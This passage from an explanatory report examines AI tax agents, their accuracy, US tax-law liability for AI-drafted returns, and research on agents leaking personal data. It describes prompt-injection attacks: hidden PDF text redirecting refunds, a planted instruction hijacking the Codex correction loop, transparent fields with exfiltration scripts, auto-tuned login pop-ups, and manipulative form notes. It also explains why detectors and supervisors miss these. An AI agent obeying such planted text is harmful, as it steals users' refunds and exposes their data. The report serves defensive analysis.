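micro1's *Realm* is closer to that work because it gives models the source documents and asks for a complete return. In its April 2026 results, three models passed about 50% of the checks on copying values from documents, 40% on intermediate totals and 23% on final values such as the tax due. The company, which supplies data to AI developers, concludes that long calculations are the bottleneck. But a model that fails half of the copying checks has trouble before the calculation begins, and a tax engine cannot repair a wrong input. The three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all have newer versions, so the percentages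 are probably out of date.

### What citations and expert review catch

Tax AI's citations show where its values came from, which is most useful for catching misreadings. If the draft shows wages of $16,200 and the citation leads to a W-2 that shows $61,200, the accountant can spot the error in a few seconds.

A draft can also put correct figures in the wrong place. In one TaxCalcBench case, a taxpayer had earned $1,222 in interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of taxable interest, but the penalty belonged on a different schedule. Citations would have led to two correct figures, so only someone who knew the rule would have seen the mistake. This is a good reason to have an accountant review the draft, because an ordinary user approving her own return may not know what to look for.

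Missing values are harder to notice, because an empty field has no citation. If a client forgets to upload a form from her broker, everything in the draft may still match its source. An accountant might remember that last year's return had dividends and ask about them. TaxLab tests whether AI agents can ask about missing information. It withholds some facts from each case, and the agent can learn them only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right question.

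The post gives no figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. If accountants caught nine out of ten errors in the 60-field example, wherever they occurred, the chance that a field is still wrong after review would fall from 3% to 0.3%. The share of error-free returns would rise from 16% to about 84%, leaving a mistake in about one return in six. Reviewers may also become less attentive as drafts improve, because they will open many citations without finding anything wrong. But an accountant who signs a return may face penalties for some errors, which gives her a reason to keep checking.

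Neither safeguard works well when the source document is false. If the PDF labeled as a corrected brokerage statement had no hidden text but reported a $2,000 loss that never happened, Tax AI would copy the loss correctly and cite the page. The accountant would open the page, see $2,000 and approve it. The citation might even make her more confident, although it shows only that the number matches the document.

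To find the forgery, she would need outside evidence, such as a statement downloaded directly from the broker. Tax AI reconciles some values across several files, which could expose a forged document that contradicts a real one. But the post doesn't describe checking values against records outside the client's files and the tax engine.

Provenance could help more against hidden instructions like the one for the false overtime deduction. A citation to the exact spot would take the accountant to an apparently blank part of the page, which would reveal more than a citation to the whole document. The post does not discuss prompt injection, so it is unclear how Tax AI would respond to such text.

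### Whether corrections could carry a planted error forward

Tax AI's developers use the accountants' corrections to improve it. Software compares each draft with the filed return, field by field, and groups similar differences. For example, if accountants keep filling in the number of rental days that Tax AI left blank, the team turns those cases into a test. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigates the cause, edits the code, reruns the tests and proposes a change for engineers to review.

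Judging from the design, a false value might enter this process and affect later returns, but Srinivasan and colleagues report no case of this.

A forged figure that the accountant approves would not trigger a correction, because the draft and the filed return would match. If the team later used that return in a test, the expected answer would contain the forged figure, and a better version of Tax AI that flagged it would lose points.

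False corrections could do more damage. If Tax AI reads a figure correctly but an accountant changes it because of a forged letter, the false figure in the filed return is treated as the right answer. One such case should have little effect because the team acts on repeated differences, so an attacker would have to deceive accountants in the same way many times. Honest mistakes seem more likely to cause this problem. If many accountants misunderstood a new deduction, their corrections would form the kind of consistent pattern that the team acts on.

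An attacker could also reach Codex more directly, through the client's source documents, which Codex can read to find the cause of an error. Some of these documents come from third parties, and a landlord's PDF, for example, could contain an instruction written for a coding agent. Codex's read-only access prevents it from altering the documents but not from following instructions in them. Because Codex can also edit the product's code and the graders that score the results, a hijacked Codex might propose a harmful change and weaken the test that should catch it.

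Several people would have to miss the problem before it reached a client. The team reviews repeated differences before they become tasks, and ambiguous cases go back to the product team. Each change must pass the new test and a broader set of older tests. Engineers decide whether to release it, and accountants still approve every return. As described, the loop changes the code around the model but not the model itself, so engineers can read and reverse each change.

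These checks make it unlikely that one planted document could corrupt the product. They are weaker against a false pattern that many accountants have accepted, because the tests take their expected answers from filed returns. An engineer could therefore approve well-written code that reproduces the wrong answer. Rechecking a sample of the expected answers against records from employers and brokers would reduce this risk.

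### TaxGPT's agent, which works through a browser

In March 2026, TaxGPT (2026) announced an agent for accounting firms that enters the data differently. It collects W-2s and other documents from a folder or from the software clients use to send them. It then opens the firm's tax software in a browser, types in the figures as a human preparer would, runs the software's checks and flags anything that needs judgment. A second agent compares the finished return with the documents and lists sensitive items for an accountant to approve.

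Working through the browser lets the agent use any web-based tax program, even one that other software can't connect to directly, but it probably also requires broader permissions. Tax AI, as its developers describe it, converts documents into a fixed set of values and passes them to known fields, so text planted in a document would mainly put those values at risk. A browser agent could click anything its login allows. In an accounting firm, that may include other clients' returns, and a hijacked agent might copy data from one client's file into another's.

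TaxGPT says it encrypts data and controls access firm by firm. Those measures should keep other firms out, but they alone would not stop an agent from opening the wrong client's return within the same firm. The second agent is useful against typing errors but less reliable against planted text, because it reads the same documents and might be misled by the same instruction as the first agent.

TaxGPT claims a 90% cut in first-draft time and projects that a 20-person firm would save 45 minutes per individual return. If both figures describe the same returns, a first draft used to take about 50 minutes, so these returns are much simpler than the ones that took Crete's accountants eight hours of data entry. The announcement gives no accuracy figure. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, a September customer story about another company that builds agents for accountants,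 doesn't give one either. It reports a gain of about 20% in Basis's internal test scores, but not the number of errors left in the finished workbook.

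## Who signs, who pays and who may see the data under United States tax law

An accountant who approves a return that Tax AI drafted takes on legal duties. A taxpayer who files with the help of a consumer agent usually has no such reviewer, so most of the duties fall on the taxpayer. The Internal Revenue Code imposes these duties on people and companies, and most of the duties clearly apply to AI-drafted returns. It is less clear whether an agent can sign for someone, and whether the company behind the agent counts as a tax preparer.

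### How a taxpayer signs an electronic return

Section 6061 of the Internal Revenue Code requires taxpayers to sign returns in the way the Treasury prescribes (Counsel Stack, *Signing of returns and other documents*). Section 6065 requires a written declaration under penalties of perjury (GovInfo, *Internal Revenue Code*). Under section 7206, signing a false return is an offence only if the person acts wilfully and does not believe the return is true.

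A taxpayer signs an electronic return with a five-digit PIN. Publication 1345, the IRS rulebook for companies that file individual returns, describes two ways to use it. With the self-select method, the taxpayer also gives last year's adjusted gross income or PIN so the IRS can check who she is. With the practitioner method, she signs a separate authorisation form instead. Section 6061(b), also on GovInfo, gives an approved electronic signature the same civil and criminal effect as one in ink.

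According to the IRS's answers to preparers' questions, a taxpayer can choose any five digits except all zeros as a PIN, and two people can choose the same ones. The PIN therefore does not work like a password. The IRS instead checks the Social Security number and last year's figures. It also compares the birth date with Social Security records but does not reject a return over a mismatch.

Form 8879 lets an electronic return originator, a firm the IRS has authorised to start electronic filings, enter or generate a client's PIN. In the IRS's draft of the December 2026 revision, the client herself still declares under penalty of perjury that she has examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete. The firm must have her signed form before it sends the return.

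Form 8879 shows five amounts from the return: adjusted gross income, total tax, tax withheld, refund and amount owed. It does not show the bank account that will receive the refund. In the earlier example of a brokerage statement with hidden text, the agent changed only the account number, so all five amounts would still be right. Under the instructions, taxpayers should verify their direct deposit details, but they have to open the return itself to do this.

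The taxpayer must sign again if later changes move her total income or adjusted gross income by more than $50, or her tax, withholding, refund or amount owed by more than $14. A false overtime deduction that cut her tax by $600 would therefore require a new signature. A new account number would not change these amounts, but Publication 1345 forbids filing companies to alter deposit details after the taxpayer signs. Neither rule applies to changes the agent made before she signed.

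### Whether an agent can sign for its user

No statute, regulation or court decision appears to settle whether an agent that clicks the final button has signed the return for its user. The answer probably depends on what the user did beforehand. If she reads the finished return, types her PIN and asks the agent only to click "submit", she has almost certainly signed it herself, and the agent has merely sent it.

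Suppose instead that she gives the agent her PIN and last year's return, tells it to finish and file, and goes to work. She intended to file and chose the tool. Under section 6064, her name on the return is also prima facie evidence that she signed it, so a court will assume she did unless there is evidence to the contrary. Courts have also accepted joint returns that only one spouse signed, if the other tacitly consented.

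The IRS assumes in its procedures that a person reviews the return. Publication 1345 describes taxpayers entering their own PINs "using keystrokes after reviewing the completed return", or authorising a filing firm to enter them. The IRS does not allow a husband to enter his absent wife's PIN. Treasury regulations let a human agent make someone's return only in limited circumstances, such as illness, a long absence from the country or special permission from the IRS. The agent also needs a power of attorney. Software on the taxpayer's laptop is not an authorised filing firm and cannot hold a power of attorney.

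A court would probably still hold her responsible for the return, because she asked for the filing and would have kept the refund. Her failure to read the return would more likely count against her than excuse her.

Her position is stronger if she told the agent to stop at a draft and planted text led it to file anyway. She could then argue that she never signed, and the record of the agent's steps would be her best evidence. However, courts generally do not treat an unsigned return as valid, so if she owed tax and the deadline had passed, winning the argument could expose her to a late-filing penalty of 5% of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25%. She would usually pay less by correcting the return than by arguing that she never signed it.

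### Who counts as a paid preparer

Under section 7701(a)(36), a tax return preparer is a person who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return for compensation, or who employs others to do so. A company can be a "person" here, but an AI model cannot. The definition excludes anyone who provides only typing, copying or other mechanical help. Publication 1345 treats corrections of arithmetic, spelling, transposed digits and misplaced entries as mechanical. Any other change is substantive, and a filing company that makes one can become a preparer.

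An agent that decides whether a repair bill is deductible does more than mechanical work, which is a reason to treat its developer as a preparer. In Revenue Ruling 85-189, the IRS found a developer of conventional software to be a preparer and subject to some of the penalties. But people who use ordinary consumer tax software file their returns as self-prepared. It is also debatable whether a $17 monthly subscription to a general-purpose agent is compensation for preparing a return. No authority appears to settle whether the developers of products like Computer for Taxes are preparers.

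Under section 6694, a preparer who takes an unreasonable position that understates a client's tax owes the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for the return, unless the preparer shows reasonable cause and good faith. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty is the greater of $5,000 or 75% of the fee. An accountant who charged $800 would owe $1,000 for an unreasonable position, and so would a developer that earned $17, if it counted as the preparer.

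The law is clearer for accountants like those at Crete, who may generally rely in good faith on what a client provides, without verifying it, unless it looks wrong or incomplete. An accountant who accepted a convincingly forged brokerage statement would probably not owe a penalty. She would be harder to excuse if the statement was genuine and the AI had misread it, because she had the correct figure.

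In *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, published in The Tax Adviser, a former IRS commissioner calls the split of responsibility between the signing preparer and the AI vendor "legally unclear". He lists prompt injection among 20 risks for tax authorities but not among the 15 for tax preparers. This omission is surprising because preparers' systems routinely read documents from clients and third parties.

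### The 20% penalty and the software defence

If a taxpayer underpays because of negligence, section 6662 adds a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. Negligence includes any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the tax law. The 20% penalty also applies without negligence if an individual understates her tax by a substantial amount, usually defined as more than the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax.

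A taxpayer whose negligence leads to a $2,000 underpayment owes the $2,000, a $400 penalty and interest on both. The IRS sets the interest rate each quarter at three percentage points above a federal short-term rate and compounds the interest daily. At 7%, a year's interest on $2,400 would be about $174, for a total of $2,574.

Section 6664 removes the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, but she still owes the tax and the interest on it. Whether she qualifies usually depends most on how hard she tried to get her tax right. The Tax Court has applied this test to people who blamed their software.

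In *Bulas v. Commissioner* (2011), an accountant blamed TurboTax for mistakes on his own return, and the court upheld the penalty. The court had said in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax software is only as good as the information a person puts into it.

The taxpayer in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011) avoided the penalty. He had bought a more advanced version of his software to handle an unfamiliar K-1 reporting his wife's income, but he entered the form incorrectly and left income off the return. The court treated the error as an isolated mistake by someone who had tried to comply. It decided the case under its simplified procedure for small cases, so the decision is not a precedent.

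The reasoning in *Bunney* is harder to apply to an agent, because the software itself chooses what to enter. A digit misread by an agent resembles the slip in *Olsen*, but Olsen did the work himself and could describe the care he took, which a taxpayer who approved a draft without reading it could hardly do.

She might instead compare the agent to a human adviser. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty if they gave a competent professional accurate information and relied on the professional's advice in good faith. But Treasury regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer, and an AI model is not a person. She could argue that the advice came from the company that built the model, although the company's terms may say that it does not give tax advice.

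If her return were hijacked, whether she owed a penalty would depend largely on what she could have noticed. Even a careful reader can't see white text in a PDF, which supports a claim of reasonable cause. But she could see the false $5,000 overtime deduction on the finished form, and she would know she had not worked overtime. Under the regulations, failing to check a deduction that would seem "too good to be true" to a prudent person is a strong sign of negligence. If the IRS proved negligence, she would owe a $120 penalty on the $600 underpayment.

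### Who may disclose return information

Two sections restrict what tax businesses may do with clients' information. Section 7216 makes it a crime for a preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose the information or use it for anything other than preparing a return, unless the client consents or an exception applies. The maximum sentence is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 for each improper disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year, and does not require proof that the preparer acted knowingly. Both set higher amounts for cases connected with identity theft.

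For these rules, "preparer" has a wider meaning than in section 7701. Treasury regulations include companies that develop software for preparing or filing returns, even if they charge nothing, as long as they hold themselves out to taxpayers or preparers as offering such services. Perplexity advertises a tax feature with its own menu option, so it may well qualify. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and never advertises it for taxes probably does not, even if thousands of people paste their W-2s into it.

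Neither section penalises a taxpayer for disclosing her own information, including by uploading her return to a website. If the recipient is not in the tax business, the sections do not bind it, and her protection comes mainly from the company's terms and privacy policy and from general consumer and privacy law. The same W-2 can therefore have much stronger legal protection in an accountant's system than in a chatbot's history.

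An accountant who wants to use an AI vendor may need the client's consent. Publication 1345 lets filing companies share return information without consent in order to prepare or file a return. Under the regulations, however, this exception does not cover sending the information abroad or to a company that makes "substantive determinations" about the tax. A vendor that only extracts numbers from a W-2 probably fits the exception, but one whose model chooses deductions may not. The accountant would avoid the problem by getting the client's written consent.

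Planted text could make a firm's agent leak a client's file. Publication 1345 warns that security failures leading to unauthorised disclosure can bring penalties under either section, so a firm could not safely assume that only the attacker would be held responsible. Companies authorised to file returns must also report a security incident to the IRS by the next business day after confirming it.

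### Permission to see IRS records

Form 8879 covers the signing and sending of one return. Taxpayers can use two older forms to give someone access to their IRS records.

| Form | Who can receive the authority | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8879 | A firm that the IRS has authorised to file returns | Enter the client's PIN and send the return she reviewed | Decide what she declares to be true |
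| 2848 | A person eligible to represent taxpayers, such as a lawyer, accountant or enrolled agent | See records and deal with the IRS on the listed taxes and years | Cash her refund, or sign her return except in limited circumstances |
| 8821 | Any person or organisation she names | See records for the listed taxes and years | Represent her or sign anything for her |

An AI model could not be the representative on Form 2848, but the company that runs it could be the recipient named on Form 8821. That form would give much narrower access than the password to a taxpayer's IRS account. She could limit it to her 2025 income tax, for example. A hijacked agent could not use this permission to file a return or change her bank details, but it could still disclose whatever it read.

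Access under Form 8821 could also help catch forged documents. The IRS keeps copies of the W-2s and 1099s that employers and brokers send it, and a firm could compare these with the client's uploads. The comparison might expose a forged brokerage loss that both Tax AI and the accountant had missed. However, the IRS's records for the latest year may be incomplete during filing season.

### What the IRS said about AI tools in 2026

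The IRS has not banned taxpayers or preparers from using AI. In *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026*, a news release of 5 March 2026, it advises taxpayers to verify any information or calculation from AI and not to rely on AI's answers to complex questions. It also warns about "ghost preparers", who prepare returns but refuse to sign them, and reminds taxpayers that they are legally responsible for what these preparers file. The release does not apply the term to software, but someone who files an agent's unsigned draft is in a similar position to a ghost preparer's client.

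On 24 June, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which oversees tax practitioners, issued a longer alert. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full. Practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces and may not rely on AI alone. They must handle client data only in secure tools that their firm has approved. Firms should train staff, vet outside vendors and document their procedures.

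According to the alert, practitioners who bill for hours that AI saved them may also break the rule against unconscionable fees, and the office wants them to pass the savings on to clients. Firms that adopt systems like Tax AI would need to consider this when they set fees.

The Syracuse Law Review's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* says the alert applies existing ethical standards. The article deals mostly with invented citations, careless review and leaks of client data, and does not discuss prompt injection. It does not directly address whether an agent may file a return, though it says final decisions must rest with qualified professionals.

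### What a user can do after a hijacked return

If the figures are wrong, the taxpayer can file an amended return on Form 1040-X and pay the missing tax with interest. If she amends before the IRS contacts her about an examination, the regulations generally treat the extra tax as if she had reported it on the original return, so there is no accuracy penalty. If the IRS finds the error first, she can still argue reasonable cause. She should keep the original documents, including the one with the hidden text, along with the agent's activity history and any notes of what she checked.

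A stolen refund is harder to recover. Publication 1345 warns that taxpayers cannot change the deposit account after the IRS accepts a return. Neither the IRS nor the Treasury office that issues refunds takes responsibility for a deposit misdirected because of error, negligence or malfeasance by the taxpayer, the filing company, the bank or their agents. That list does not include outside attackers, but the IRS could argue that the taxpayer erred by not checking the account number. The taxpayer can ask the IRS to trace the payment and ask the bank to return it, but the IRS cannot force the bank to return the money.

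The IRS sends no more than three electronic refunds to any one account, which limits large-scale theft. An attacker who redirected the refunds of a hundred users would need at least 34 accounts.

If the attacker took her Social Security number, she can request an Identity Protection PIN, a six-digit number from the IRS. The IRS rejects an electronic return in her name without the PIN. She should keep the PIN away from the agent until she is ready to file.

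She might also seek compensation from the company behind the agent. Her case would rest on its contract with her, on negligence or on consumer law, because the penalties under sections 6694, 6713 and 7216 go to the government. Some sellers of tax software promise to repay penalties caused by their calculation errors, but a wrong account number from a planted instruction is not a calculation error. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) accuses accounting software companies of promoting AI tools while passing liability for errors to their clients.

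She may therefore have to bear the loss herself, at least at first. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, has warned that taxpayers are ultimately responsible for the information on their returns. Siegel made the same point to CBS News about a return that Claude gets wrong. If an accountant had signed the return, she could also pursue the accountant, who would often have professional insurance.

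## How LoginTrap and GapLeak get personal data out of agents

A taxpayer cannot take back a Social Security number that her agent has typed into the wrong page, though she can amend a return to remove a false deduction. In two experiments, agents entered personal data where it did not belong. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied ordinary web pages and added a pop-up that presented logging in as the next step. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only the questions in a normal-looking form, with no hidden commands.

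### Hidden fields, from autofill to agents

Browser autofill raised a similar problem years before AI agents. Silver and colleagues showed in 2014 that password managers could expose passwords by filling them in without any action from the user. Lin, Ilia and Polakis (2020) studied forms with hidden fields. A page might show boxes for a name and an email address but hide others for a phone number and a home address, and a browser that filled in the whole form would disclose all four. Gautam and colleagues (2024) added that scripts on the page and browser extensions could read a password once the browser had filled it in. Guo and colleagues, who review this work, point out that these studies start with a login box or form already on the screen. An agent first decides whether the task requires the form at all.

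*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the hidden field to agents. Its Environmental Injection Attack requires control over a page's code, which an attacker could get by working for the site or by tampering with a code library the site uses. The attacker copies a real field, such as the one for a recipient's name, makes the copy transparent, and adds a hint to its label that the name belongs there. An agent that works from the page's code finds both fields and may fill in the copy. If it does, a script waits until the agent has stopped typing for a second, then sends the text to the attacker and deletes the copy. The agent then carries on with its task, so the user sees nothing wrong.

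The researchers tested the attack on SeeAct, a research agent, using 177 steps from saved copies of real websites. With OpenAI's GPT-4V, the most effective version captured the personal data in 70% of the steps. The agent completed only 78% of the steps correctly without an attack, so 70% was probably close to the maximum. The weakest model leaked far less, but mainly because it could rarely fill in a field correctly. GPT-4V is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

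The 70% figure also overstates what the attack adds, because someone who controls a page's code can already copy whatever a visitor types into the genuine field. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on a second target, the user's whole request to the agent, which nobody would normally type into the page. A request to a tax agent might mention a separation, a lost job or a debt, along with the figures.

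Attempts to steal the whole request failed completely at first because SeeAct decides what to type from a screenshot, where transparent text does not appear. It uses the page's code only afterwards, to find the field. When the researchers made the planted text faintly visible, GPT-4V typed the full request into the planted field in up to 16% of steps, though the two other models never did. The researchers tried three warnings about prompt injection in the agent's standing instructions, but these made almost no difference to either attack.

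### A login request that looks like part of the task

In LoginTrap, the attacker copies a real page, adds a pop-up to the copy, and builds a login page that the pop-up leads to. This does not require access to the real site's code. The attacker does not know what the user has asked for, which model the agent uses, or what instructions its developer has given it.

The agent sees a faithful copy of the page with a pop-up on it. The pop-up has a short message presenting login as necessary to continue, a login button and a close button. Asking for personal data there would look more suspicious, so the request comes on the next page, which has a form for sensitive details and a description written to match the copied site.

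The statement has to work for tasks the attacker can't foresee, so Guo and colleagues automated the writing. A language model summarises the page, guesses what people might do there and writes several statements that give different reasons for logging in. Two more models then read the page with each statement on it and predict what an agent would do next. One of them also has a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. If both predict a click on the login button, the statement passes. If no statement passes, the software rewords, shortens, expands or combines the most promising ones and tries again.

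An agent has good reason to take such a notice seriously. Many websites require an account, and an agent that refused every login could not download a W-2 from an employer's payroll site. Logging in also doesn't conflict with the user's request, since the agent can treat it as a step toward completing the task. For example, the woman with the W-2 might ask her agent to check the rules for the overtime deduction. If the agent opened a copy of a tax guide that required a login, it might fill in her name, email address and Social Security number from the W-2 already in its prompt, and then go back to reading about overtime.

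The test used 80 copied pages and 1,175 ordinary tasks in travel, shopping, entertainment, information and other services. Each agent received made-up personal details with its task and could take at most five actions. Guo's team first ran Browser-Use, an open-source agent, with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive data in 86%, so more than nine in ten clicks led to a disclosure.

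The models differed mostly in what they did after the click. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed the form, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left it unfinished, stopped early or returned to the original task. The researchers attribute this to persistence, which makes an agent better at finishing tasks but also makes it finish the attacker's login. Each of the 80 pages obtained data from every model at least once in nine attempts.

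The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agents. Browser-Use chooses each action directly, LiteWebAgent first describes an action and then finds the matching button or field, and Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking progress. The attacks had an average success rate of 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%. LiteWebAgent was harder to exploit, perhaps because its extra step gave it more chances to select the wrong element or leave a field empty. Skyvern's progress checker offered little protection, and the researchers suspect it may even have helped the attack by keeping the agent on a bad plan.

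These percentages apply only after the agent has reached the attacker's copy. They do not measure how often an agent would get there through a search result or a link. The agents also had the personal data in their prompts from the start, as a tax agent would after reading a W-2, but an agent looking up a rule for someone usually doesn't need that data.

Guo's team tried defences in the wording of the user's task, in the agent's standing instructions, and in a supervisor that reviewed the agent's actions. These defences reduced the leaks but did not stop them. The researchers recommend that defences also check whether the user's original task needs a login, instead of checking only whether the page looks suspicious.

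The web address is another clue, since a copied page cannot have the original's address, but agents may make little use of it. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of agents on reconstructed scam sites, reports that they detect scams mainly from what the pages say and that hiding the address has only a small effect. Yet one agent still fell for a site that promised an 8,000% return after 450 days and displayed an invented endorsement from Elon Musk. A good copy of an honest page would contain far fewer such warning signs.

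Ordinary software can check the address more reliably than an agent can. A password manager normally offers a password only on the site where the user saved it, so an agent that could get passwords only from the manager would have none to enter on a copy of that site. A Social Security number isn't tied to a particular site, but limits on where an agent can send data could tie it to one.

### Oversharing with no attacker

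Agents also disclose too much on honest websites. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the real Amazon and eBay, giving them shopping tasks mixed with personal background that the tasks did not need. In one example, a person with diabetes wants cheap glucose test strips, and the background mentions her divorce. The agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box, or by typing "single mom", which could let the website infer it. The agent can also reveal the divorce without typing, by clicking on a filter for divorced people or scrolling through products for single mothers.

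The study covered 180 tasks with two agents, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for 1,080 runs in total. Every combination of agent and model overshared. On Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o disclosed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text, so a filter on typed text would have missed most of these disclosures. A tax agent could disclose personal details in the same way, for example by opening a tax site's pages on gambling losses or bankruptcy while logged in to the user's account.

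Many of the disclosures were fairly harmless, however. The study counts a preference for Bluetooth as irrelevant to buying test strips, even though the user in one prompt says she wants strips that connect to her phone. An agent that selects a Bluetooth filter for her is arguably doing its job. In a sample of search queries, all three models left out irrelevant health information but included lifestyle preferences. The counts show that agents are poor at separating relevant details from irrelevant ones, but they are a weak measure of harm.

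In a small test with 13 invented shoppers, instructing agents to avoid irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, possibly because it drew the model's attention to those details. Removing the irrelevant details from the prompt beforehand worked better and also helped the agents with their tasks, raising Browser-Use's success rate by up to 17.9 percentage points. Roh and colleagues also report an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, but the gains they list for each site and prompt style average less than 8 points, so the overall figure probably uses a different baseline.

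Data minimisation means giving an agent or a website only the data that a task requires. In the SPILLage test, the prompt was the only source of personal details, so cleaning it removed them all. But many agents can also open files, accounts and calendars, and GapLeak uses these sources.

### GapLeak: a form with one question too many

The attacker in GapLeak runs a website and controls only its form, including the fields, the notes beside them and the error messages. All the text is visible and relevant to the user's task. To protect her privacy, the user has prepared a short summary with the information the form should need. But the form also requires one item missing from the summary, which the agent can find in more sensitive records it can open. Cheong and colleagues call this an information gap.

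Suppose a customer wants to return a purchase. She gives her agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return, but the form also requires a detail stored in her account. The agent searches her order history, billing page and address book, and everything it reads there enters its prompt. It then reaches optional fields with notes suggesting that a billing detail or a second contact might help avoid delays. The agent has already read both and may enter them to be helpful, although a person would probably leave the fields blank.

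The agent in this example stays on the user's task throughout. Its designers may have followed two common privacy principles, data minimisation and least privilege (giving a program access only to what it needs). The researchers argue that these principles restrict what an agent is supposed to use, but that it can still access the rest of the user's records.

This criticism applies only to least privilege given as an instruction. If the surrounding software had blocked the order history, the agent could not have copied anything from it, so GapLeak is a good argument for enforcing permissions in software. The experiment's basic prompt also did not forbid the other records. It told the agent to start with the summary in a collection of materials, which a human assistant might well take as permission to open the rest.

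The researchers built four invented scenarios: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They tested three agents (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each combination ten times. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. This figure combines two scores from the runs that completed the task, 36.2% for excess information about the user and 38.6% for information about other people, such as relatives and referees. It is not the percentage of runs that leaked data.

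The score for the user's own data is the average of the percentage of sensitive categories the agent disclosed and the same percentage weighted by sensitivity. The return form has five categories with a total weight of 16. An agent that disclosed billing details (weight 5) and order history (weight 2) would score 40% on the first measure and about 44% on the second, for an overall score of 42%.

Results varied widely between agents. DoBrowser, a browser extension that reads a page and acts on it in a single step, scored between 66% and 79% for the user's own data in every scenario except the job application. Agent-E scored much lower, but it completed only 10% to 20% of its tasks, so it seldom got far enough to submit anything.

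To isolate the effect of the gap, the researchers added the missing item to the summary and left the form unchanged. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on BrowserUse fell from 58.1% to zero. They conclude that the gap is the main cause of the leaks, but some of their other results do not fit this conclusion well. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. The notes beside the optional fields also had a large effect without any gap. When agents had all the ordinary records from the start, replacing a neutral return form with the manipulative one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 2.6% to 91.9% and GPT-5.4's from zero to 85.8%. Both Gemini models stayed at zero.

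In the job application task, the missing item was an email address, and three models invented one in every run instead of searching for it. They leaked nothing, but every application failed. The researchers suggest that models guess values with a predictable format and search for those that are hard to guess, such as order numbers.

### What the GapLeak defences achieved

Cheong's team tried two instructions as defences. The milder one recommended using the summary and avoiding sensitive records. The stricter one listed the permitted sources and fields and told the agent to leave anything else blank. Across all agents and scenarios, the share of runs that completed the task without leaking rose from 10.3% with no defence to 20.8% under the mild instruction and 23.3% under the strict one. The strict instruction also made agents less likely to finish the task, which they did in only 29.8% of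 runs. In the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 became so cautious that they wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields, and the form rejected these entries.

If 29.8% of runs under the strict instruction finished and 23.3% finished without leaking, about 22% of completed tasks leaked. The paper's introduction puts that share at 77%, which may instead be the share of all runs that did not end in a clean success, including runs that failed without disclosing anything. Without a defence, about three-quarters of completed tasks leaked by the same calculation, so the instruction helped considerably.

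Agents often opened the sensitive records even when they submitted nothing from them, so the researchers proposed a check at the point of submission. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compares each entry with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose content does not come from the summary. In tests of BrowserUse with three models, this reduced the score for the user's data from 32.4% to 1.2% and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. The share of completed tasks stayed at 65%.

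The check never clears a required field, because the form would then fail. GPT-5.4 sometimes filled the required work experience field with an employer's name and a job title that were not in the summary, and the check left them there. An attacker who knew about the check could exploit this exemption by making more fields required. A check that waited for the submit button would also be too late on a page like the one in the Environmental Injection Attack, where a script sent the data one second after the agent stopped typing.

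A user who approves the form before submission may not do much better, according to Cheong and colleagues. By then the agent has read the sensitive records and filled in the fields, and the user has to spot unnecessary personal data in a form that looks finished. They think oversight works best when it controls which records the agent opens.

### Why a detector of hostile instructions may find nothing

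Some defences against prompt injection scan a page for commands aimed at the agent. The table shows why such a scan could miss all four kinds of leak, and what might reveal them instead.

| Study | What steers the agent | Why a scan may miss it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | A hint in the label of a transparent field | It reads like an ordinary label | A second, invisible field for the same item |
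| Guo and colleagues | A pop-up that presents login as the next step | Honest sites display similar notices | A task that needs no account, or the wrong web address |
| Roh and colleagues | The user's own background information | The page contains no hostile text | A search or click that reflects an irrelevant detail |
| Cheong and colleagues | A missing item and notes beside optional fields | The text is visible, polite and on topic | An entry copied from a record outside the user's summary |

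Liao and colleagues submitted their altered pages to VirusTotal, a service that scans for malicious code, and it flagged none of them. LoginTrap's statements had already got past a model that was reminded to be suspicious, so the selection favoured wording that works despite such a reminder.

A stricter filter that blocked all transparent elements would break legitimate pages that use them for animations. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would be useless for forms, because it needs the labels and notes to know what belongs in each field. For example, it should follow "Enter the amount from box 1 of your W-2," even though that instruction comes from a third party.

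The notes in GapLeak influence the agent, so whether they count as prompt injection depends partly on the definition. But a detector that reads only the page would find nothing hostile in a suggestion to add a second contact. To detect the problem, it would also need information about what the user asked for, which records she provided and where each entry came from.

### A refund estimate that asks for a Social Security number

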